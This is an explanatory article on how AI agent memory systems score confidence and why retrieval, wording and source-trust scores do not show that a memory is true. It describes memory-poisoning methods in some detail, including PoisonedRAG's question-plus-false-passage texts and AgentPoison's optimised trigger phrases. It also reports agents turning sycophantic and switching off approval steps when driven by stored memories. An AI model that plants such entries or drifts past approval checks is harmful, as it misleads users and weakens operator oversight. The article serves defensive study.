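# Confidence scores in agent memory and whether they show that a memory can be trusted

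## Agent memory and the four things called confidence

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task step by step, calling tools such as a web browser or a database and reading what they return. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next. It works from its context, the text that the program gives it for the current task, and the length of that text is limited. Many agents therefore have a long-term memory, a store outside the model where the program saves statements in one session and retrieves some of them in another. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) defines memory as the ability to keep, organise and selectively recall information across interactions.

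A memory entry is a single item in the store. It can be a fact, a summary or the record of a past task. According to Microsoft (2026), assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot now retain information between conversations, including personal preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions.

Agent memory overlaps with retrieval-augmented generation and long-context models, which also give a model more information to use. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the prompt. Long-context models accept more text at once. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from both by its life cycle, which requires decisions about what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. Software usually makes these decisions without human supervision, which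 is why memory systems often attach a number to an entry and why people read that number as confidence.

### The life of one entry

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent, and an engineer mentions in a chat that the company's live service runs on PostgreSQL, a common database system. At the end of the session, a language model reads the session record and extracts the statement "the production database is PostgreSQL" as worth keeping.

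That record contains more than the engineer's words. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source memory systems, and the record passed to memory in those tests held the user's request, the model's messages, the tool calls, the tool results and the final answer. A memory can therefore come from a web page the agent read as well as from the engineer's remark.

The next step is deciding what to store, and some systems keep almost everything. When Yang and colleagues planted a text in a tool result, four of the five systems kept at least part of it in about 98 to 99% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, kept it in 61%, possibly because the model that extracts its facts drops some of the detail.

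Consolidation is the step in which a language model rewrites conversation into short stored facts, often merging them with older ones. In some systems, a single model call both extracts the facts and rewrites them. If an engineer writes "I think prod is still on Postgres, but check", the stored entry may omit the "I think".

The entry stays in the store until a later request retrieves it. A week later, a colleague asks the agent for a backup script. The memory system compares the request with its entries, ranks them and returns a few, and the program inserts their text into the model's context ahead of the request. The model can't see an entry's scores or origin unless the program inserts those too. Based on the retrieved text, the agent writes a backup script for PostgreSQL and perhaps runs it. The record of this session then goes back to the memory system as material for new entries.

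### Four quantities, four questions

At least four different quantities along this path go by the name of confidence.

| Quantity | Question | Who or what sets it | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score | Does this entry match the current request? | A search function, afresh for every query | Retrieval |
| Stored confidence | How likely is the content to be right? | The memory system, from a model's estimate, a rule or a record of past results | Storage, updating, ranking or use, depending on the system |
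| Expressed confidence | How certain does the wording sound? | The writer of the statement, and then the model that rewrites it | When a model reads the entry; in some systems already at extraction |
| Source trust | How far does the system trust the channel that the entry came through? | The designer or operator of the system | Storage, updating or retrieval |

The retrieval score is the number users of a memory system see most often, and it concerns relevance. Different systems calculate it differently. The system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), for instance, adds a measure of similarity in meaning to a measure of importance based on success on past tasks. Neither measures whether the entry is true.

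Of the four, only stored confidence is meant to estimate whether a memory is true. It belongs to the entry and does not depend on the query. Mubit's *Trust, confidence, and staleness*, the documentation of a commercial memory product, strictly separates it from the retrieval score and warns developers that a relevant memory may be wrong. In its example, an outdated fact about a customer's subscription plan has a retrieval score of 0.77 and a stored confidence of 0.31. These figures illustrate the design but are not evidence that Mubit's stored confidence reflects whether a memory is true, which would have to be measured.

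Expressed confidence is how certain a memory's wording sounds, from "maybe" and "if I recall" to "confirmed" and "definitely". It has no database field of its own, but some systems have a model read the wording and turn it into a stored confidence. Source trust depends on where a memory came from, regardless of its wording. The same sentence gets a higher trust level when an engineer types it than when it is scraped from a web page.

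The model's confidence in its final answer is a fifth number, separate from these four. Mubit returns it as a separate value for the whole answer. It can be high because the model found one clear statement in its context and nothing that contradicted it, even if the statement is false. A correct answer doesn't show that the agent's memories are correct either. An agent with a false entry about the database may still answer correctly if it happens to read the right configuration file first. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influences an agent's action from what supports it as evidence, and point out that a false memory item can cause an action without providing any evidence for it.

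### One planted entry, four readings

Now let the same store acquire another entry: "the production database is MongoDB". MongoDB is a different database system, and a backup script written for it would not back up the company's data. The company never moved to MongoDB. Somebody placed the claim in a web page that the agent read during an unrelated task. The example comes from Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, who tested a false report of a change to MongoDB against an experimental memory system called Nous. (PostgreSQL as the true value is an addition here, to give the falsehood something definite to contradict.)

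When somebody asks which database production uses, the two entries should get similar retrieval scores, because they differ only in the database they name. Comparing each entry with the question does not favour the true one.

Wording can favour the false claim. Nous has a component that estimates a statement's reliability from how sure it sounds. When Singh wrote versions of the false claim in an authoritative style, the component gave them a mean reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged phrasing. This establishes that wording can raise such a score. But Singh both wrote the claims and built the component that scored them, so the result does not show how often an outside attacker would succeed against a product in use.

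Source trust gives the opposite result. In Singh's simulation of the attack, the channel that carries the false claims has a trust level of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, however the claims are worded. Singh set that level by hand, so the simulation assumes that the system knows which channel a statement came through and how little to trust it.

The planted entry's stored confidence depends on how the designer chose to set it. A system that takes the number from the entry's wording would store about 0.96, while one that lets the source set a ceiling would store at most 0.2. A system like Mubit's relies largely on how an entry has performed in earlier tasks, and a new entry has no good results yet to count in its favor. Mubit advises treating an entry with a high retrieval score and a low stored confidence as a hypothesis and verifying it before acting.

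Companies do change databases, and an honest report of a migration would read exactly like the planted one. Mubit's software handles real changes by letting a newer fact supersede an older one, which it marks as stale. This rule is sensible when a customer changes plan, but in the running example it could mark the true PostgreSQL entry as stale if nothing checks the source of the newer claim.

### Thresholds and memory poisoning

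A confidence threshold is the minimum score an entry needs for the system to store, retrieve or use it. Han and colleagues' first question about how a memory system writes entries is "Who decides what should be stored, and under what confidence threshold?" Applying a threshold also requires deciding which score to compare with it. With a threshold of 0.7, the planted MongoDB entry passes if the system uses the 0.96 from the entry's wording, but fails if it uses the 0.2 from the entry's source.

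Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into an agent's memory so that the agent later retrieves it and acts on it. Microsoft's definition covers unauthorised instructions as well as false facts. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) cites a definition from the security organisation OWASP, which describes persistent corruption of agent memory that influences future decisions. Both definitions include what happens after the content is stored. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) accordingly measures several stages separately: how many attempts to write a poisoned entry succeed, how many poisoned entries are still active after a dormant period, how many poisoned retrieval candidates pass the retrieval gate into a prompt, and whether the agent then picks a risky tool. Setting a threshold at one of these stages does not change the others.

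### Why persistence matters

A false statement in a chat without memory affects only that session. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misstates a user's preference, causing the agent to forward outgoing invoices to an attacker's address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the instruction as a preference may forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

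In 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions each, Yang and colleagues added a malicious instruction once, to a tool result in the first session, and then let the agent carry on with normal work. Depending on the memory system, some form of the planted text came back in 33 to 90% of later tasks, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8 to 21% of them. When they had a second model refine the instruction for each memory system, 9 to 46% of later tasks were affected.

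Retrieving the planted text often had no consequence. With the unrefined instructions, agents in four of the systems took the attacker's action in only about a quarter of the tasks where the text was retrieved, and in Mem0 the share was about 14%. Memories that already held a long, harmless history were also much harder to exploit. With around 50 earlier conversations stored, the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0 and 5%, though in one system, Memora, 45% of the sequences still contained at least one later task in which the attack worked. The planted texts were all instructions, so the results may be different for a plain false fact about a database.

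When the agent retrieves the planted text and acts on it, the record of that session also goes into memory and may produce new entries with the same content. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, and suggest that several matching entries can make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement.

Delay makes the cause hard to find. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, a University of Calgary researcher describes an analysis of 2,614 simulated attacks. Some kinds of attack looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction and escaped tests that examined one step at a time. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that companies often mistake an AI memory's permanence for accuracy, when an entry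 may have survived only because nothing removed it.

### Seen in the wild, or shown by researchers?

So far, memory poisoning has mostly been demonstrated by researchers, who produced the best-known cases. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported in November 2026 that attackers were not yet using the technique broadly. Habler's MemoryTrap attack compromised the memory of the coding agent Claude Code, and the flaw has since been fixed. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a travel assistant, built by the security company Forcepoint, that read hidden text on a web page, stored it as a trusted fact and later recommended a fake booking provider. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, though laboratory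 success rates may reflect idealised conditions. *MemSecBench* (2026) gives a reason to take that caveat seriously. It compares earlier evaluations and finds that most of them simulate, omit or fail to connect at least one link in the chain from planting a false entry to retrieving it to its effect. For example, a test that begins with the false entry already in the store doesn't measure how often such entries get in.

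The clearest evidence of real attempts to plant memories involves marketing. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses, that tried to plant promotional entries in the memories of AI assistants. The prompts were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Microsoft counted attempts, and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Many of the prompts tried to influence which sources the assistant trusts, by asking it to remember the company as trusted or authoritative.

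Openly malicious cases are rarer. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, identifies 49 as likely malicious and names one that poisons the agent's memory with attacker-controlled content. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes malware that alters the configuration files of AI coding assistants to persist unnoticed. These files resemble memory because the agent rereads them every session, but no model extracted them from a conversation and they have no confidence score.

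When a memory system attaches scores to its entries, the practical question is whether an agent can trust an entry because it scores high. An agent that relies on a retrieval score infers truth from relevance. One that relies on expressed confidence infers truth from tone, and one that relies on source trust infers the accuracy of one statement from the reputation of its channel. Stored confidence may be little more than one of these three under a new name, although it seems the safest starting point because somebody designed it to estimate truth. A score is worth relying on only if it is higher for true entries than for false ones, both when nobody is interfering and when somebody writes a false entry designed to score high.

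## Retrieval scores and why a close match can be false

Most agent memory systems calculate their retrieval scores from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred to several thousand, that a trained model produces from a piece of text. Texts about similar things get similar lists.

It helps to picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Cosine similarity, the most common retrieval score, measures how nearly two arrows point in the same direction:

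cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

Here q and m are the embedding vectors of the query and a memory entry. The dot product q · m multiplies the numbers at matching positions and adds up the results. Dividing it by the vectors' lengths, ‖q‖ and ‖m‖, gives a similarity that depends only on the angle between them. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

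Top-k retrieval returns the k entries with the highest scores, for instance the top five. Because it selects by rank, it returns k entries even when none matches well, unless the designer also sets a minimum score.

### What the scores predict

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on retrievers trained in two ways. In contrastive training, developers give the retriever a question, a passage that answers it and other passages that don't, and adjust the retriever until it places the question closer to the answering passage than to the others. In end-to-end training, they train the retriever together with a language model and adjust it to find passages that help that model predict text. Both methods reward finding useful text. Most of the useful text in the training data may well be accurate, but neither method could teach a retriever which database a particular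 company runs.

Keyword scoring is older and needs no training. The standard method, BM25, raises an entry's score for each query word the entry contains. Rare words add more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction keeps long texts from scoring high just because of their length. BM25 is good at matching exact names and codes but weak at matching paraphrases, so some memory systems run it alongside embeddings.

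A reranker is a second model that rescores a short list of candidates. The usual kind, a cross-encoder, processes the query and one entry together, whereas an embedding model processes each text separately. Joint processing makes the cross-encoder slower, but better at detecting entries that share the query's words and are about a different subject. Developers train it on pairs of texts labeled for relevance, so its score is again an estimate of relevance.

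### Two database entries with the same score

A colleague might ask, "Which database does production use?" when the agent's memory holds both the true entry naming PostgreSQL and the planted one naming MongoDB.

BM25 gives the two entries identical scores because they have the same length, share the same words with the question, and differ only in a word that the question doesn't contain.

A toy embedding with three numbers shows how cosine similarity can give a true entry and a false one the same score. The first number represents databases, the second represents live systems, and the third represents the product a text mentions, positive for PostgreSQL and negative for MongoDB. The question mentions no product, so its embedding is (3, 2, 0). The true entry is (3, 2, 1) and the false one is (3, 2, −1). Both entries have a length of √14 and a dot product of 13 with the question, so both score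 13 / (√13 × √14), or about 0.96.

Real embeddings have no such labels, and the two scores would probably differ a little. The difference would come from how the two product names relate to the words of the question in the model's training text, and either entry could score higher. A reranker doesn't settle which entry is true, since both answer the question and are therefore relevant.

A better model of the same kind would not help either, because these scores depend only on the text of the query and the texts in the store. If the company did move to MongoDB tonight, the false entry would become true and the true one false, but the scores would not change.

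For the same reason, a cosine similarity of 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between two vectors, does not mean that an entry has a 90% chance of being true. If the scores in the toy example were probabilities, the two contradictory entries would each have a 96% chance of being true, which is impossible. Other retrieval scores don't even look like probabilities, because they have no fixed upper limit. These include BM25 and the plain dot product, which some retrievers use without dividing by vector length.

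Someone could measure how often entries with a similarity near 0.9 are correct by checking a large sample by hand. The result would apply only to that store and those questions, and a high figure might just mean that nearly everything in the store was correct.

### From Generative Agents to current systems

The historical model for scoring agent memories is *Generative Agents* (2023) by Park and colleagues, who simulated a small town of characters run by a language model. Each character kept a growing list of observations and retrieved from it with a composite score:

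score = a × recency + b × importance + c × relevance

Recency decays exponentially with the time since the character last retrieved the memory. A language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is formed, with brushing teeth at the low end and a break-up near the top. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Park and colleagues scaled each part to run from 0 to 1 and gave all three the same weight.

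The score was meant to produce believable characters, and it suits that purpose because people do recall what is recent, striking and relevant. But the recency and importance terms can make it a worse guide to truth. When two contradictory entries are equally relevant, those terms decide which ranks higher, and a planted report that production has just moved to another database would score high on both. Retrieving an entry also resets its recency, so an entry that is retrieved often stays near the top whether it is true or false.

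Current systems mostly keep the relevance term and build more elaborate stores around it. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) describes Mem0 as retrieving extracted facts by embedding similarity, and Memori as combining cosine similarity with BM25. Hindsight includes a cross-encoder reranker. Other systems follow links after the first search. Memora, for example, can retrieve the original conversation that a fact came from.

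Flynt tested whether such systems can retrieve the wanted entries without unwanted ones. The test store held 35 entries, many of them deliberately similar, and each test case specified which entries had to be returned and which must not be. Plain cosine search found every wanted entry with each of three embedding models, but only about 9% of what it returned was wanted. A model with 4,096 numbers per text did no better than one with 768. For Mem0 and Hindsight, an average of 6% of the returned entries were wanted. For one question about a login service, Mem0 returned 18 entries, of which one was wanted.

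This is partly because a system that always returns a long list can't be precise when only one or two entries qualify. Flynt also built Tenure, the system that won with a perfect score, so the comparison between products needs independent confirmation. Tenure filters entries by project and status, then matches names and known aliases with BM25. The result for the three embedding models is easier to accept. It suggests that similarity finds related entries more reliably than the right entry, even when every entry was written in good faith.

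A close match can also be false because it is out of date, even when no attacker is involved. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) warns that a stale entry, such as a note about a function since deleted from the code, can still rank highly. It calls retrievability "a precondition for using trust, not a source of trust", and, like Mubit, advises checking a retrieved entry before acting on it.

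### Writing an entry so that it is found

Anyone who can guess what users will ask can raise an entry's retrieval score by phrasing it like the question. Suppose the planted text repeats the colleague's question before naming MongoDB. In the toy embedding, the product name now makes up less of the text, so the entry's arrow turns towards the query, say to (3, 2, −0.5). The similarity rises from 0.96 to 0.99, and the false entry now ranks above the true one. Honest entries rarely get this advantage because their writers, like the engineer who mentioned PostgreSQL in passing, usually aren't trying to match a future question.

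*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that plants false texts in a document collection. Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that each text must meet. It must rank among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the language model to the attacker's answer once it is in the context (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question is very easy to retrieve but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. The first part secures retrieval and, in the simplest version, is just the question itself. The second is a short false passage, written by a language model, that supplies the answer.

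They planted five such texts for each of 100 target questions per dataset. The collections held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the system retrieved the top five for each question. The table shows the results when they used only one of the two parts and Google's PaLM 2 model answered the questions. In each cell, the first figure is the share of retrieved texts that were planted, and the second is the attack success rate.

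| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| False passage only | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| Question and false passage | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

The question on its own was retrieved as well as possible but had almost no effect. The middle row is more worrying for ordinary memory systems, because a plain false passage, with nothing added to help retrieval, succeeded more than half the time on all three datasets. Knowing the retriever's internals made little difference, since an attack that used them to tune the text also reached 97% on Natural Questions.

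These results are from 2024, and the models tested have long been superseded. The setting also favoured the attacker, who knew the question in advance and could fill all five places with planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows only one planted text per question, which removes the second advantage, and reports better results than earlier attacks on several datasets.

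### AgentPoison's cluster

An attacker who can't guess what a user will ask can choose a short trigger phrase instead. In AgentPoison, the attacker writes a few entries into an agent's memory. Each entry pairs a harmful action with an ordinary request that contains the phrase. The agent behaves normally until a user's request contains it too.

Requests about different subjects are normally scattered across the embedding space, so a handful of planted entries would be close to only a few of them. Chen and colleagues searched for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into one small, otherwise empty region. Their search minimises the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as triggered requests move away from the centres of the clusters that ordinary entries form, and another that shrinks as triggered requests move closer to one another. Further constraints keep the phrase readable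 and make the harmful action likely. The planted entries also contain the phrase, so they sit in the same region and are the nearest entries to any triggered request, whatever its subject.

Chen and colleagues tried this on a driving agent with about 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 passages and a healthcare records agent with 700 experiences. On average, all the retrieved entries were poisoned in 81.2% of tests. The agent chose the target action in 59.4% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, and the end-to-end success rate was 62.6%. The paper's summary gives an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the end-to-end one. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1% on average.

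The end-to-end rate also needs careful reading, because it measures the final outcome and may include failures with causes other than the attack. In one set-up of the healthcare agent, retrieval succeeded in 96.7% of tests and the agent then took the target action in only 7.7% of them, yet the end-to-end rate was 68.9%. The same agent handled only about a third of its ordinary tasks correctly when nobody was attacking it.

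Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, repeated the retrieval test with and without the trigger phrase in the user's request. Retrieval success was 100% with the trigger and 25% without it, at similarities of about 0.78 and 0.45 respectively. The attack therefore needs a way to get the phrase into a request as well as write access to the memory. The planted content was equally false with or without the trigger. Gowda's defence treats unusual closeness to users' queries as a warning sign.

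### Retrieval in newer memory systems

In tests by Yang and colleagues, how often a memory system returned a planted instruction depended partly on how the system searches. With the unrefined text, A-MEM, which searches linked notes, returned the instruction 90% of the time, and Memora 86%. The rate was 65% for Letta, which keeps a core memory permanently in the context, and 57% for Mem0. Graphiti, which turns conversations into a graph of relations, had the lowest rate, at 33%. In one banking test, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned only extracted relations, which did not include the text.

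When Yang and colleagues let a second model refine the instruction, most of the gain in A-MEM and Letta came from the generation condition. The share of retrievals that led to the attacker's action rose from 23% to 47% in A-MEM and from 24% to 64% in Letta, while retrieval in A-MEM rose only from 90% to 93%. Ordinary text from a tool result was already close enough to later requests to be retrieved before the refinement.

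The attacks worked less often in memories that already held a long, harmless history, partly because other entries matched the requests better than the planted text did. That history cut Letta's retrieval rate from 56% to 8%, and A-MEM and Memora each lost more than 30 percentage points, although the planted text was no less harmful than before.

### Memory search as a trust boundary

A close match can also mislead without being false. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines entries that match the query but should have no influence on the task. It calls memory search a trust boundary because the search determines which stored text can shape the agent's next action.

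The experimenters tested three memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS) and the personal agent OpenClaw, each with six language models ranging from Qwen-3-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each test, interactions first put relevant memories into the store. The agent then received a task, and the experimenters recorded its answer or tool call. Other language models judged the results.

Three of the four kinds of test involved an honest user and truthful memories. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life affects an unrelated task, as when a medical detail influences a work email. In sycophancy, the agent agrees with a belief the user once expressed when it should be objective. In tool-call drift, a user trait such as impatience leads the agent to change a safety setting, for instance by switching off an approval step. In the fourth kind of test, a malicious user first planted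 a harmless-looking background, such as a role or a project, and later made a harmful request that seemed to fit it.

The rates below are averages of the results for each of the six models. The last column gives the lowest and highest average among the four systems.

| Failure | Test cases | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain leakage | 200 | not reported | 27–31% |
| Sycophancy | 200 | 19% | 40–45% |
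| Tool-call drift | 105 | 39% | 61–76% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 750 | 3% | 19–23% |

The paper's baselines are inconsistent. Its introduction puts tool-call drift without memory at 5.1%, but the results for individual models range from 22.9% to 54.3%. The introduction suggests that memory causes almost all of the drift, but by the higher figures, drift is already common without memory, and memory makes it considerably more common.

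The choice of language model affected leakage more than the choice of memory system. Across the same four systems, leakage was 71 to 81% with Qwen-3-8B and at most 2% with GPT-5.1. A good model can evidently ignore much of what a similarity search returns. GPT-5.1 was less robust in its tool calls, where drift rose from 28.6% without memory to between 37 and 49% with it.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network called MemGate that rescores the candidate memories before they reach the model. Each of its 1,640 training examples pairs a query with one memory that should influence the answer and one that should not. In OpenClaw with GPT-4o mini, leakage fell from 27.0% to 3.5% and compliance with harmful requests from 16.8% to 4.4%, but sycophancy fell only from 33.5% to 31.5%. The score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

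A score can be trained to predict something more useful than closeness. MemGate's score predicts whether an entry is appropriate to the query, but it uses only the embeddings of the query and the entry. Both database statements are appropriate to the colleague's question, and MemGate has no information about which database the company runs. Ranking the true statement higher requires information from outside the query and the entry, which is why some designs add a term for source trust.

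### The case for retrieval scores

Retrieval scores are still worth using. An agent with thousands of entries has to leave nearly all of them out of its context, and relevance is the obvious way to choose. An entry has to be relevant to be useful, though a relevant entry can still be false. For example, an entry about the office coffee machine can't help with a backup script, even if it's true.

A low score is therefore a sound reason to leave an entry out, although a high score doesn't show that the entry is true. The agent loses nothing by omitting text that has no bearing on the task. Filtering out low scores also removes planted text that doesn't match. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, one rival attack produced texts that the system never retrieved for Natural Questions, and its success rate was 2%. Returning fewer entries also helps. Zhang and colleagues found in *Beyond Similarity* that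 retrieving more memories improved answers up to a point, but that retrieving too many brought in more misleading ones.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence for filtering out weak matches in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*. Their software decides whether an agent should use its memories, based on relevance, agreement among the memories and the risk of the task. Relevance alone predicted the right decision no better than always choosing the more common one. But in the 45 cases where relevance was below 0.4, including it raised the share in which the software declined to use the memories from 20 to 40%, an increase of only nine cases. Across all 3,600 cases, including relevance slightly lowered accuracy, from 62.7 to 61.2%.

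An accurate entry can also score low. If the engineer's note had said "prod is still on PG", a keyword search for "production database" would miss it, and an embedding search might rank it below the planted sentence, which uses the full terms. Leaving out low-scoring entries would then remove the only one that contradicts the false claim. A designer can reduce this risk by storing aliases, as Tenure does, or by setting a low minimum score and returning several entries that disagree. The agent can then see the conflict, but it can't use the retrieval scores to decide which entry is true.

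## How a confidence value is assigned to a memory and updated

Retrieval scores don't show which of two contradictory entries is true, so some memory systems also store a confidence value with each entry. There is no standard formula for this value. The table lists seven methods, and many systems combine several.

| Method | Input | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by a language model | The text the entry came from | A model can judge a claim by reading it |
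| Token probabilities | The probabilities of the words the model wrote | Likely wording is accurate |
| Rule-based scores and penalties | Features a program can check, such as shared words or a conflict with another entry | The feature goes together with truth |
| Reading of hedges and assertions | Words such as "maybe" and "confirmed" | People sound sure when they are right |
| Counts of repeated observations | The number of statements that agree | The statements are independent |
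| Feedback from use | Results of tasks that used the entry | Tasks succeed because the entry is true |
| Decay with age | Time since the entry was written or updated | Facts go out of date at a steady rate |

### A first value from a language model

The simplest method is to have the model that extracts a memory also rate it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called BeliefMem that does this. During extraction, BeliefMem prompts the model for a number called "prob" for every memory, but the prompt doesn't define what a value such as 0.6 means. Liao and colleagues state that the stored values are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

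BeliefMem then forces the first value into the range from 0.7 to 0.9. If the model rates the engineer's remark "I think prod is still on Postgres, but check" at 0.3, the entry still starts at 0.7, so the stored number can't show that the first report was doubtful.

Confidence numbers that aren't accurate as probabilities can still help an agent choose between conflicting memories, as long as the better candidate gets the higher number. BeliefMem keeps competing values for the same attribute, such as PostgreSQL and MongoDB, and shows the agent both, each with its number. When Liao and colleagues withheld the numbers, the agent's success rate in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, fell from 59.9% to 51.8%.

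In the Hindsight memory system, described in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), opinions, such as a view on remote work, have confidence scores, but plain facts, such as one about a database, do not. The score represents how strongly the agent holds the opinion. It depends partly on how sceptical, literal and empathetic the operator has set the agent to be, and agents with different settings form different opinions from the same facts.

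A system could compute confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model for a rating. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole entry, but longer entries then score lower because of their length. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and twenty give about 0.36. Averaging per token removes that effect. The more serious problem is that the score measures how likely the wording is. A model that has just read "MongoDB" on a web page will give that word a high probability when it copies the claim into memory, even if the claim is false.

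Nous, Singh's experimental system, sets a memory's initial confidence value from the speaker's tone. A model scores each statement using a fixed rubric, which also treats self-corrections such as "actually" as a sign of certainty. Statements written to sound confident received a mean value of 0.95, and hedged ones received 0.23. The gap was almost as wide for hedges missing from the rubric, such as "don't quote me", so the model evidently did more than match a list of words.

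This method needs the original wording. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that consolidation can make hearsay sound like settled fact. If that happens before the system reads the tone, the hedge is already gone.

### Word overlap as confidence

Some systems calculate a score before storing anything. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe A-MAC, which gives each candidate memory m a weighted sum of five numbers between 0 and 1:

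S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

U is a language model's estimate of how useful the memory will be. C is confidence, N is novelty compared with existing entries, and R is recency. T depends on the type of statement and is higher for lasting preferences than for passing moods. The weights add up to 1. A-MAC stores the candidate if S(m) reaches a threshold, which was 0.55 after training.

The confidence term measures how closely the candidate matches something in the conversation. It uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The term is meant to catch details that the extracting model made up, and a detail with no counterpart in the conversation does score low.

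However, a false statement scores high if somebody really made it. If the record includes the planted web page and the model copies the page's sentence "the production database is MongoDB" word for word, the overlap is 1. The true entry "the production database is PostgreSQL" shares only the word "is" with the engineer's hedged remark, so its overlap is 0.14 in the version of ROUGE-L that weights both texts equally.

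Because the score is a sum, the other terms can also make up for missing support. With equal weights, a candidate with 0.8 on each of the other four terms and zero confidence would score 0.64 and pass the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested A-MAC on labelled candidate memories from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations. They measured F1, which combines the share of admitted memories that were worth storing with the share of memories worth storing that the system admitted. A-MAC scored 0.583, against 0.541 for the best rival. Removing the confidence term lowered the score by 0.015, while removing the statement type lowered it by 0.107. The labels marked whether a memory was worth keeping for later tasks, so even a perfect score would not show that A-MAC can tell true memories from false ones.

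The improvement is also smaller than it looks. In the threshold tests, A-MAC's best F1 was 0.571, but a threshold low enough to admit every worthwhile memory, and nearly twice as many others, gave 0.529. The results by subject don't fit the headline F1 either. An overall F1 must lie between the values for its parts, which were 0.482 for personal conversations and 0.338 for professional ones.

A program can check whether the evidence supports a memory's meaning instead of checking for shared words. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examines whether the interaction history justifies a memory when it is written, including evidence that the entry's source reference leaves out. It counts both unsupported memories that the system keeps and supported ones that it discards as errors. Other rules check for warning signs. For example, Singh cites a defence by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues that bases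 trust on an entry's content and on patterns in it.

### Rules for updating the number

Hindsight has the simplest update rule. When a new fact arrives, the system finds related opinions, and a language model classifies how the fact affects each one. Confidence rises by a fixed step α if the fact reinforces the opinion, falls by α if it weakens it, and falls by 2α if it contradicts it. Confidence stays between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, confidence in an opinion about the programming language Python goes from 0.70 to 0.85 and then to 0.55, which fits a step of 0.15.

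*Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) criticizes this design because Hindsight checks whether facts agree with one another but not whether acting on them works, and because a single number doesn't show why confidence dropped.

A weighted average at least records how much evidence lies behind the number. *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) uses one to track users' feelings about things:

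C_new = (C × W + S × P) / (W + S)

The updated confidence value is the weighted average (C × W + P × S) / (W + S), where C is the current value, W is the weight of the evidence so far, P is the new observation and S is its strength. W then grows by S. For example, a value of 0.9 with a weight of 4 drops to 0.74 after an observation of 0.1 with strength 1. With a weight of 19, it would drop only to 0.86.

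**The Bayesian rule.** Nous stores a probability for every known value of an attribute. A statement with reliability r gives likelihood r to the value it names and divides 1 − r equally among the others. Nous multiplies each value's current probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two values, this amounts to multiplying the odds:

new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

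Suppose PostgreSQL and MongoDB start with even odds, and a statement with r = 0.9 names PostgreSQL. The odds become 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1. Each further statement like it multiplies the odds by 9, so after four statements they are 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1, a probability of about 99.98%.

With two known values, a claim with r = 0.5 doesn't change the odds. Below 0.5, a claim counts against the value it names, so a claim for MongoDB with r = 0.2 multiplies the odds of PostgreSQL over MongoDB by four. Capping reliability by source can therefore stop planted claims from raising the odds of the value they name, even when there are many of them. With n known values, the neutral point is 1/n, so a claim with r = 0.2 has no effect when there are five candidate databases and slightly helps the database it names when there are six.

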